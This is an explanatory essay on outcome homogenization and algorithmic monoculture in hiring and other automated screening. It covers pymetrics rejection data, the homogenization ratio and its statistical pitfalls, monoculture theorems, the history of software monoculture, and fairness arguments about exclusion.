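# Outcome homogenization: a harm to the people rejected, or a warning of catastrophic correlated failure?

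## What outcome homogenization is and why two groups of researchers worry about it

Outcome homogenization occurs when the same people receive the same outcome from many separate decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. Researchers study it mainly in hiring, lending and education, where many organizations now buy their screening software from a handful of vendors. They call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a field planted with one crop can fail all at once, and it raises the further worry that organizations relying on the same software could fail together.

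Two cases show how different these worries are. In the first, a woman applies for jobs at ten employers that all screen applicants with the same vendor's software, which scores how people play a set of online games. The software marks her "do not recommend" all ten times, and no recruiter opens her file. Nothing has malfunctioned, and each employer hires somebody else. In the second, the vendor ships a faulty update one morning, and scores reach the same ten employers scrambled or not at all. This holds up every applicant that day, strong or weak, along with all ten personnel departments. By evening the vendor has restored the old version, and applications move again.

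Real applicants have been in the rejected woman's position. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of about 3.4 million people who applied through one vendor, pymetrics. Among those who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, a higher share than chance would give. The same paper presents the bad morning only as a possibility, and with a different vendor, HireVue. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms as of May 2023, so a long outage there could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

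The woman bears her loss alone, and it can last because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. The faulty update harms everyone who happened to be hiring or applying, and most of that harm stops when the vendor repairs the software. An auditor could find the outage from a log of which systems were down and when, but would have to follow one person across ten employers to find the woman's case.

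### The terms

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share data, models or a vendor. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) used the term for the case where everyone relies on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened it to include systems built in similar ways, for instance from the same training data or on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks). The wider sense is more useful in practice, because rejections in the pymetrics records clustered on the same people even though the researchers could identify only 42 models that served more than one company. *Polyculture* means that different decision-makers use different algorithms.

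A person experiences *systemic rejection* when every system they encounter rejects or misjudges them. Outcome homogenization describes the whole population, and researchers measure it by comparing the observed rate of systemic rejection with the rate expected if decisions were independent. Homogenization does not require software, since hiring managers who share a prejudice, or who all want the same skills, will also turn away the same people, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Their 2022 paper calls the individual's experience "systemic failure", which a bank supervisor would take to mean the collapse of a banking system. The 2026 hiring study avoids this confusion by using the term "systemic rejection".

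*Simultaneous failure* means that many AI systems fail in the same period, whoever bears the consequences. A later section discusses how many systems must fail, and how bad the consequences must be, to count as a catastrophe. *Structural risk* is the broader category. It arises from how many actors and systems are arranged and interact, and it doesn't require a faulty system or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) developed the idea for AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. According to the essay's text on GovAI's site, analysts had mostly sorted AI harms into deliberate misuse and accidental system failure, but some dangers, such as AI unsettling nuclear deterrence, fit neither category. For example, if ten employers each sensibly pick the best vendor and so end up with the same one, they create a structural risk without intending to.

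### From potatoes to operating systems to job applicants

The standard agricultural example is the Irish famine of 1845–49. Irish farmers had planted a single, genetically identical variety of potato, and one rot destroyed the crop. South American growers traditionally kept many varieties, each suited to its own soil and climate, so no single disease could destroy them all.

In *CyberInsecurity*, the security researchers Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the comparison to computing. They argued that Microsoft's dominance had exposed nearly every desktop to the same attack; Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. (A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report, but said that the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.) The report's most durable point is that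 redundancy, meaning spare copies of a system, guards against random faults but does little against "cascade failure", in which an attack spreads from machine to machine. A spare can replace a broken machine, but it has the same vulnerability to attack, so protecting against cascade failure requires different kinds of machines. The worms Nimda and Slammer had recently caused such failures, and could spread with little information about each new target.

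The reply came after the US Air Force decided that all its new desktops should carry virtually the same software. In October 2007 two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, gathered experts to consider the security consequences. Their workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates three kinds of attack. Configuration attacks exploit the way a machine has been set up. A monoculture helps against these because experts can lock down one setup, whereas among thousands of different setups somebody will have made a mistake. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software, and a monoculture makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit assumptions built into one machine about another. Diversity can hurt here, because more kinds of machine in a network mean a greater chance that an attacker can compromise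 one and use it to reach the rest.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that the usual view of monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads". They favoured a uniform platform combined with automated diversity, which makes small random changes to each copy of a program, such as where it keeps things in memory. These changes leave the program's function intact but can break an attack written for another copy. According to the workshop report, the experts found no measure of diversity with predictive value for particular classes of attack. An organization could count its operating systems, but it could not tell from the count which attacks it had become safer from. It is similarly difficult to judge the danger of simultaneous AI failure from a homogenization score.

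In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010), one of the original critics, softened his position. He still thought monoculture dangerous, but noted that the Storm worm had reached only between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, patches and antivirus software. He also doubted that a little diversity helps much. Potato growers had hundreds of varieties, he argued, but two operating systems are hardly better than one and cost more to run well.

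The comparison fits finance well. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar methods of judging credit failed together when the economy worsened. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets and make them more stable* reports a similar argument from an economist and an ecologist that when all banks do the same thing, each may lower its own risk while making the whole system more likely to collapse.

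In hiring, the crop analogy fits only half the problem. The faulty update resembles a blight that destroys a whole crop. The woman with ten rejections is a different case, because all ten employers can turn her down and still fill their jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against letting a quick analogy with agriculture settle the matter. This seems right, at least for exclusion, because crop failure does not explain what, if anything, is wrong with how she was treated.

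### A loss with no breakdown and no particular victim

Kleinberg and Raghavan found a cost of monoculture that can arise without a sudden shared failure or an applicant whom every firm rejects. They imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's algorithmic ranking. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every firm that uses it gets the same list with the same errors. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, whereas a separate evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. The two firms can end up with worse hires, on average, than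 if neither had used the algorithm. The pattern resembles Braess's paradox in road traffic, where adding a road can slow every driver down.

The theorem depends on two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still worth more, on average, than the second candidate on that list. In symbols, if π and σ are the two rankings and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates in π, then E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0. This condition makes a second, independent ranking useful. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better when the rival ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which both firms adopt the algorithm and both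 are worse off as a result. But if the algorithm is far more accurate than the humans, both firms adopt it and both gain.

Whether the conditions hold depends on how the errors are distributed. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They have also been proved to hold when the ranker sees each candidate's true value plus Gaussian or Laplacian noise, but only for three candidates. With fifteen candidates and Laplacian noise, the first condition can fail, and a firm may then do better with its rival's algorithm than with an equally accurate evaluator of its own. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, a firm gains nothing by using a separate ranking instead of a shared one, and sharing does no harm.

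The result shows that a loss is possible, but in the worked examples it is modest. With three candidates and Gaussian noise, Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) construct a case in which the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain drops from roughly 0.552 to 0.551. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved that firms' self-interested choices yield at least half of the best achievable total, however many firms and sources of advice there are. They divide the candidates whom firms would hire under the best arrangement into those an earlier firm has already taken and those still available. If the taken candidates account for at least half the value, the firms have already captured that value. If the available ones account for more than half, firms could profit by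 switching strategy, unless they were already doing about as well.

The ceiling also depends on the assumptions that no candidate has negative value and that every source of advice is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and Raghavan had allowed hires who cost more than they produce, and in that setting monoculture can turn a positive total into a negative one, which no ratio can bound. The 2026 paper calls its answer reassuring. That is fair for the average quality of hires, though losing up to half the achievable value would still be a large loss. The ceiling does not cover an outage or what happens to any one applicant.

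### Two worries and one score

Researchers who focus on the applicant treat systemic rejection as a harm in its own right. Bommasani and colleagues designed their 2022 measure so that good overall accuracy would not hide the people whom every system fails. They also have a practical concern, since long unemployment drains savings and damages health, and repeated rejection may push some people out of the labour market. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, moving from polyculture to monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. The pymetrics study cannot settle this, partly because it has no outside measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for all ten positions.

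Researchers who start from the shared dependency ask what happens when it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a small number of general-purpose models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one vulnerability could cause failures in several sectors at once. It adds that models from separate developers may also share weaknesses. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that many British financial firms may depend on the same few outside models without any one firm being able to see or remove the common exposure. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which ran simulated markets of AI agents, finds the problem mostly in rare, very large losses. These claims are about what would follow if a widely used model failed, not how often that happens.

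Both groups worry about many organizations relying on the same few systems. Rejections occur every day and a regulator can count them, but catastrophes are so rare that a regulator who waits for enough of them to measure has waited too long. A homogenization score based on rejections would be a convenient warning of catastrophe if it also tracked that risk. The 2026 hiring study does not assume that it does. Bommasani and colleagues urge agencies to monitor systemic rejection and monoculture, but they discuss vendor outages separately, as a further reason to care about monoculture.

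Suppose a regulator orders the vendor to lower its homogenization score. The vendor could make each employer's model weigh the games differently, and the woman might get two or three recommendations out of ten, but all ten models could still run on the same servers and receive the same faulty update. If the employers instead kept a second vendor on standby, they could keep screening applicants after a faulty update, but the woman would still be rejected on ordinary days. Moving half the employers permanently to another vendor might reduce both harms, or do little for either if the two vendors had built their models from the same data. When a regulator lowers a homogenization score, which of the two harms falls?

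## Measuring how often the same people are rejected everywhere

The homogenization ratio divides the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. For example, two lenders might each turn down 40% of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, the second lender turns down 40% of the 400 people the first refused, so 160 people, or 16%, get no loan from either, and the ratio is 1. If the lenders run identical software, they refuse the same 400 people, or 40%, and the ratio is 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5. If they never refuse the same person, the ratio is 0.

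### From records to a ratio

The analyst first chooses which people and systems to study and decides what counts as a failure. In hiring or lending, this may be any rejection. Where a right answer exists, as in medical diagnosis, it is usually an error. The analyst then records each person's outcomes in a table with one row per person and one column per system, entering 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of a column is that system's failure rate. A row of all 1s is a case of systemic rejection.

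Bommasani and colleagues introduced the ratio in their 2022 paper. For k systems that all judge the same people, it is

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

where f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, and so on. The product below the line is the independence baseline for the worst outcome. To get the expected share of people with exactly one failure, or two, or none, the analyst needs the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes how many heads come up when someone tosses several coins with different biases. For the two lenders it predicts that 36% of applicants get no refusals, 48% get one and 16% get two.

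Job applicants do not all apply to the same positions, so in a hiring study the analyst multiplies the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and then averages these products over all applicants.

Linking the records is usually the hard part, because an employer knows only its own decisions and privacy rules may stop an outsider from combining different employers' records. Bommasani and colleagues therefore defined a second version of the ratio for groups, which needs only each group's failure rate at each system. This version can hide cases where every system fails the same people. Suppose two systems both misjudge Alice and Bob, and both judge Angelique and Bernardo correctly. Each system is wrong half the time, so independence predicts that 25% of people suffer two errors. The actual share is 50%, so the ratio is 2. If Alice and Angelique form one group, and Bob and Bernardo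 the other, each system fails half of each group, and the group ratio is 1, the value expected under independence.

### Shared data and shared models

The 2022 paper used the ratio to test what it called the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. It first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using US census records, German credit contracts and the records of American law students, it trained models to predict two or three facts about each person, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. One arm of the experiment trained every model on the same sample of records, while the other trained each model on its own sample of the same size from the same source.

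Sharing the sample generally raised the ratio across four kinds of model, while error rates stayed almost the same, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, and the researchers warn that the trends are unstable because few people get a bad outcome from every model. In the census data, the ratio was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1.

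The results for shared models were mixed. The researchers adapted CLIP, a foundation model for images, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected the most homogenization from linear probing, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top. They expected less from fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, and the least from models trained from scratch. Probing did have a higher ratio than fine-tuning, but the models trained from scratch had the highest ratio of all. The researchers guess that these models all learned the same quirks because they were trained only on the same celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

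With the language model RoBERTa, probing again gave the most homogenization. But a method called BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged, produced about as much homogenization as fine-tuning, which changes all of them, so counting shared parameters is evidently a poor way to predict shared failures. The language tests used collections of text with no people in common, so they could measure homogenization only for groups (texts that mention men, women or neither).

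The choice of systems also affected the score. The photograph experiment originally included two more tasks, spotting eyeglasses and neckties. These were so easy that the models never failed all four tasks on the same photograph, which would have made every individual ratio zero. The researchers therefore dropped both tasks. That was reasonable for comparing training methods, but it makes the size of the ratio a poor measure of how common such failures are.

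### Commercial systems that make the same mistakes

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial products rather than laboratory models. It used an existing audit that had run services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ on eleven standard datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The audit compared three services on each task: judging the sentiment of a text, reading the emotion on a face or recognizing a spoken command. The unit of analysis was a test item, such as a photograph or a recording, not a person followed across decisions.

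In all eleven datasets, the three services were all wrong on the same item more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, and they were also all correct more often. Each ratio in this table is the observed share of items that all three got wrong divided by the product of their error rates, using figures from the paper.

| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
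|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW | Facial emotion | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 |
| DIGIT | Spoken command | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| WAIMAI | Sentiment | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT | Spoken command | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |
| AMNIST | Spoken command | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

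The last two ratios are approximate because the published rates are rounded. They are also the highest in the table, although those two datasets have the fewest items that every service fails on.

Toups and colleagues then asked whether better products help the people every product fails. They looked at each case where a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, items that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected, but only 10% of the improvement.

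The main example is Amazon's sentiment service, whose error rate on the WAIMAI texts dropped by 2.5 points between 2020 and 2021. According to the paper's introduction, none of the 303 improvements came on texts that the other services had got wrong. The detailed analysis later in the paper shows that Amazon's service did correct 78 such texts, 11.6% of everything it corrected, but also began to fail on 78 others that both competitors were already getting wrong. The 303 must therefore be a net figure (2.5% of the 12,000 texts is 300). The number of texts that all three services got wrong stayed the same, although 78 of them were replaced by others.

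One explanation for these shared failures is that some items are harder. A blurred photograph can mislead three services even if they share no code. The researchers tested this explanation in several ways. On faces that ten people had labelled, the services were more likely to fail together where the labellers disagreed, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers read the same way. The researchers also fitted a simple model in which a fraction of items is hard for every service, and the services otherwise err independently. To match the data, about a quarter of the items had to be around 3.5 times as error-prone as average. They call these values "quite extreme" and conclude that difficulty is only part of the explanation.

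Difficulty could still explain a good deal. If a quarter of the items had 3.5 times the average failure rate, and the rest were easy enough to keep the average the same, three services that had nothing else in common would have a ratio of nearly 11. Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out of their baseline, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person, and correcting for difficulty would mean choosing whose difficulty to use. They add that a person whom every system fails suffers the same consequences whatever the cause. That is a good reason to count such people, but it doesn't show whether a shared vendor or shared data caused the failures.

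Human experts also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatology models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Both pairs had more homogeneous outcomes than independence predicts, and the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. The models' homogeneity varied with skin tone, while the dermatologists' showed no significant variation. The models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest.

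### One vendor and 1,746 jobs

In the 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics records to follow real applicants from employer to employer, which they could not do in their earlier work. The 3.4 million applicants made about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. On average, the models marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". The researchers counted this as a rejection because positions attracted about 2,400 applications each and recruiters were unlikely to look beyond the recommended applicants.

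About 84% of the applicants applied only once through pymetrics, so their results can't be used to measure homogenization. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The 4% rejected from all ten positions were only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten. The evidence for homogenization is broader than those 21 people, since the observed rate of rejection from every position exceeded the baseline at every number of applications, and a statistical test across all of them found that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

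As a rough comparison, if every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, about 3% of people would have had no recommendation after four applications, and about 0.016%, or one person in 6,000, after ten. The study's baseline is more exact because it uses the rejection rates of the positions each person chose.

Shared models explain only a few of the repeated rejections. There were 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, and someone who applied to both could get the same score twice, but very few people applied to two employers through one model. More often the models were different but used the same stored game results. If two employers' models weigh a slow reaction time similarly, a slow applicant will probably be rejected by both.

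To find out whether the unlucky applicants might have done better elsewhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 applicants. This test was possible because the software always gives the same answer to the same input. None of the 939 failed every model. The least successful applicant was still recommended by 52 models, or 11%.

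The paper's introduction extends this to every applicant, but a sample of 939 is too small to support that. Even though nobody in the sample was rejected by all 495 models, the true share of people who would be could be as high as 0.3%, or more than 10,000 of the 3.4 million. Nobody applies to 495 jobs, either, and if the least successful applicant picked ten of those models at random, they would have about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all ten.

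The researchers therefore simulated a more realistic search. They drew each person's applications from a pool of models, about 145 on average, that had at least one applicant in common with the models the person had really faced. The share of people with no recommendation first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. A recommendation only gets an applicant seen by a recruiter, so someone who wants an interview would need to submit even more applications.

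The study also found racial disparities that earlier work on the same vendor had missed. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But the rule applies to individual jobs, and pooling them can hide disparities within each one. For example, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could look balanced overall.

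Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately and corrected for the false positives that so many tests would produce. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), and against Asian applicants at 47 of 883 (5.3%). Many of these positions were popular, and they drew 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If these groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

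About 60% of applicants gave no race, so the researchers expect that they have undercounted the harm. These findings do not depend on an independence baseline, and a regulator does not need proof that the applicants were well qualified before opening an investigation. The homogenization finding is more open to challenge over both the baseline and the applicants' qualifications.

### Did the shared vendor cause the excess?

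Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralized algorithmic screening. For comparison, they use an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Some of those companies probably used screening software, but they are unlikely to have shared a vendor. When Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant, the independence baseline predicted systemic rejection well. Among the 3,105 such applicants with two applications, for example, 58.2% heard back from neither employer, against a predicted 57.7%.

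The comparison has a weakness that is not discussed in the hiring study. According to the study's description of the experiment, the economists were studying discrimination, so they wrote the résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits they were testing. Real applicants differ in skill, experience and much else, and those differences alone can make rejections cluster, even when every employer decides separately. Removing them from the résumés may therefore have produced the near-independence attributed in the study to the lack of a common vendor. This explanation is inferred from the experiment's design and has not been tested.

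Differences between applicants can greatly affect how many are rejected everywhere, even if employers decide independently. Suppose that a quarter of applicants each have an 80% chance of rejection at any position and the rest have a 29% chance. The average rejection rate is then about 42%, as in the pymetrics records. About 11% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 2.7% of those who applied to ten. The share would first fall below 0.1% at 25 applications. The corresponding figures in the study are 10% for four applications, 4% for ten, and 25 applications for the share to fall below 0.1%.

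These invented numbers were chosen to come close to the data, so the match proves nothing about pymetrics. It does show that a difference between two types of applicant is enough to produce roughly the same pattern. The unlucky quarter may be weak candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, or they may be capable people who happen to be bad at the vendor's games, in which case the shared vendor is to blame. The study has no outside measure of applicant quality, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

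The dermatologists' results support the same conclusion. Their errors were more homogeneous than the models' errors, even though the dermatologists had no vendor in common. They did share a set of lesions, some harder to diagnose than others, and perhaps similar training.

In the real applications, people who find a job stop applying, so those who reach a tenth application probably include a disproportionate number who have been rejected nine times. This would push the observed rate above the baseline even if employers decided independently and all applicants were equally good. The simulation avoids this problem because it fixes the number of applications in advance and draws people from the whole pool. It still showed an excess, so early stopping cannot fully explain the result. But the simulation does not remove differences between applicants.

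Estimating applicant quality from the rejections themselves is risky, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They studied AI models answering test questions, but the problem has the same form, with a hard question in place of a weak applicant. Their baseline comes from the theory behind standardized exams. Model j answers question i correctly with probability σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the sum into a probability. In this baseline, the models' answers are independent given those quantities.

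When the researchers left question difficulty out, the models appeared strongly correlated. When they included it, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This doesn't rule out a monoculture, because the difficulty scores came from the same models' answers. In a second experiment, the researchers trained 40 random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed hardly correlated when analysed alone, because the calculation treated any case they all got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other kinds of model, some of which got those cases right, the correlation among the forests became visible.

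If an analyst estimates applicant quality from pymetrics recommendations alone, a woman whom most of the vendor's models reject will count as a weak applicant, and the analyst will miss the vendor's part in her rejections. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of joint outcomes as independent decisions about people with different hidden traits. Even with unlimited rejection data, an analyst therefore needs some outside assumption to tell whether the decisions were independent.

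They advise analysts to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which similarities the baseline should account for, and then check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. For hiring, the most useful evidence would be later job performance, or the same applicants' results from a second vendor with different tests. Until someone collects it, the 2026 study is good evidence that rejections within one vendor's system fall on the same people far more often than chance would produce, but much weaker evidence that the shared vendor is the reason.

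### How the ratio can rise while fewer people are harmed

Even if the cause were known, the ratio would be a poor guide to how many people suffer. For example, two diagnostic systems might each misjudge 20% of patients, with 8% misjudged by both. Their makers then improve them until each misjudges 2% of patients, with 1% misjudged by both. The number of patients who get two wrong answers falls from 800 to 100 in every 10,000, but the homogenization ratio rises from 2 to 25.

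| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each system | 20% | 2% |
| Both wrong, expected under independence | 4% | 0.04% |
| Both wrong, observed | 8% | 1% |
| Homogenization ratio (observed ÷ expected) | 2 | 25 |
| Covariance (observed − expected) | 0.04 | 0.0096 |
| Correlation between the two systems' errors | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Both wrong, as a share of the better system's errors | 40% | 50% |

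The problem is the ratio's denominator, which is the product of the two systems' error rates. When each rate falls to a tenth, the denominator falls to a hundredth, so joint errors would also have to fall a hundredfold to keep the ratio the same. The highest possible ratio also rises. Two identical systems with error rate f have a ratio of 1/f, so the maximum in this example goes from 5 to 50. But two identical lenders that each refuse 80% of applicants have a ratio of only 1.25, although four in five applicants get no loan.

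The same thing happens with the commercial services. All three failed together on 0.2% of the AMNIST recordings, with a ratio of about 200, and on 18.1% of the EXPW faces, with a ratio of 5. When Amazon's service became more accurate on the WAIMAI texts, the number of texts that all three services got wrong did not change, but one of the error rates in the denominator fell. With the other two services held constant, the ratio must have gone up.

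The ratio also rises with the number of systems. In the pymetrics records, the share of people with no recommendation fell from 10% at four applications to 4% at ten, while the ratio, on the rough baseline above, rose from about 3 to about 250. The ratio is also very sensitive to the assumed rejection rate. If the average position had rejected 50% of applicants instead of 41.8%, the expected share after ten applications would be about 0.1%, and the same observed 4% would give a ratio of about 40.

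The ratio does draw attention to the few people whom accurate systems still fail, as Bommasani and colleagues intended in 2022. In the example, the chance that a patient misjudged by one system is also misjudged by the other has risen from 40% to 50%, so a second opinion is less useful to the patients who still need one. The researchers also reported that their scores had little or no correlation with accuracy, but they tested only the group versions of the score, on 45 sets of vision models and 15 sets of language models. Their result does not remove the arithmetic problem for individuals.

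They considered covariance and correlation but preferred the ratio because it is simple to interpret and easier to compare between settings with different failure rates. Whether an auditor reports progress can depend on the measure used. In the table, covariance fell by about three-quarters while correlation nearly doubled.

This matters most if a regulator turns the ratio into a target, because a vendor could meet it by making its models worse. Reversing the change in the diagnostic example improves the ratio from 25 to 2, but eight times as many patients get two wrong answers. The 2022 paper cautions that optimizing the measure directly may not lead to good outcomes. An audit would be harder to game if, alongside the ratio, it reported the number of people whom every system rejected, each system's rejection rate and the number of systems.

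## Judging whether rejection by every system is unfair

An audit can count the people whom every system rejects, but the count does not show whether anyone treated them unfairly. The woman with ten rejections might complain that the software evaluated her on something irrelevant to the work, that it shut her out of a whole line of work, whatever its reasons, or that she never had a real chance. These complaints rest on different premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

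### Why one arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman published the best-known version of the complaint about irrelevance in a 2022 article on what they call "algorithmic leviathans". They start by conceding that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not usually wrong that person.

They get there by asking what "arbitrary" could mean. It might mean unpredictable, as when an employer advertises one set of qualifications and hires on another. That employer may well have treated applicants badly, but the fault is something like a broken promise. It might mean that no rule governs the decision, but software does follow rules. The most plausible meaning is that the decision makes no sense, which depends on whose purposes it should serve. If lenders had a duty to lend for the good of the borrower or the public,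 the wrong would be breaching that duty, and arbitrariness would be irrelevant. An arbitrary decision is therefore one that fails to serve the lender's own aims.

One mistaken rejection doesn't show that a lender acted unreasonably. Every screening tool turns away some good applicants, and a lender using the best tool available acts sensibly even when the tool errs. A rejected borrower would have to show that the tool performs badly overall and that the lender had evidence of this. Even then, her complaint would be odd, because it implies that the lender owes her a duty to make more money. Creel and Hellman see no such duty. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no right to have him pursue his own interests efficiently.

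Racial discrimination does wrong the applicant, but the reason can't be that it is arbitrary. Race sometimes correlates with traits an employer wants, so using it may serve the employer's aims efficiently.

Creel and Hellman think the position changes when many employers use the same tool. Machine learning systems often pick up accidental patterns in their training data. One image classifier told wolves from dogs partly by the snow in the picture, because people tend to photograph wolves in winter landscapes. A pneumonia detector relied on the word "PORTABLE", which a hospital's portable scanner stamped on its images, because patients with pneumonia were more likely to have had a scan in the ambulance. Hiring software might similarly reject everyone from a college because the few of its graduates in the training data happened to be poor employees. A good applicant from that college would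 miss out on one job if a single employer used the software, but could be shut out of the industry if every employer did.

Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life does that person serious harm, and that anyone who does serious harm needs a justification. A tool that works provides some justification because it helps the employer, while a tool that fails even its owner's purposes provides none. But Creel and Hellman doubt that helping the employer is enough when the exclusion is close to total. They therefore object to the breadth of the exclusion, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes a possible justification.

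They leave the first step mostly undefended, saying that a proper defence would take an article or a book, but they list moral theories that would support it, including ones about the range of things a person can do and be, about autonomy, and about the claims of the worst off. Few people would deny that long exclusion from work is bad for the person excluded. Their critics attack the less obvious claim that monoculture produces more of it.

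It is also unclear whether the argument covers the woman in the example, because that depends on whether a person's results on pymetrics' games predict how well she would do the job. Bommasani and colleagues mention earlier criticism of such tests, including doubts about whether the scores are stable and whether they predict success at work, but they did not measure the games' validity. Her results might reflect a real skill, or they might be as irrelevant to the job as purple shoelaces.

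### Old profiles, human readers and narrow gates

Ajunwa (2021), in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, used "algorithmic blackballing" more narrowly than people in this debate often do, who apply it to any monoculture that shuts people out. In her example, a man applies to a large company through its hiring platform, which builds a profile of him and keeps it after the company rejects him. When he applies for a different job, perhaps years later, the platform revives the old profile and rejects him again. The platform could also sell the profile to another employer, since, as Ajunwa wrote, no law prevented this.

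She gives two reasons for thinking this unfair. John supplied the information for one application, and the platform has used it for others without his agreement. He also gets no chance to present himself as he is now, including any qualifications he has gained since.

This is a complaint about stale information, which is separate from the complaint about shared software. John would still have it if ten employers ran ten different algorithms on the same old file, but not if he could submit a fresh profile each time, even to employers who all used the same algorithm. The pymetrics system is close to the first case, because it reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days but scores them with a different model for most jobs. A woman who played the games while ill would have those results used in all her applications for most of a year.

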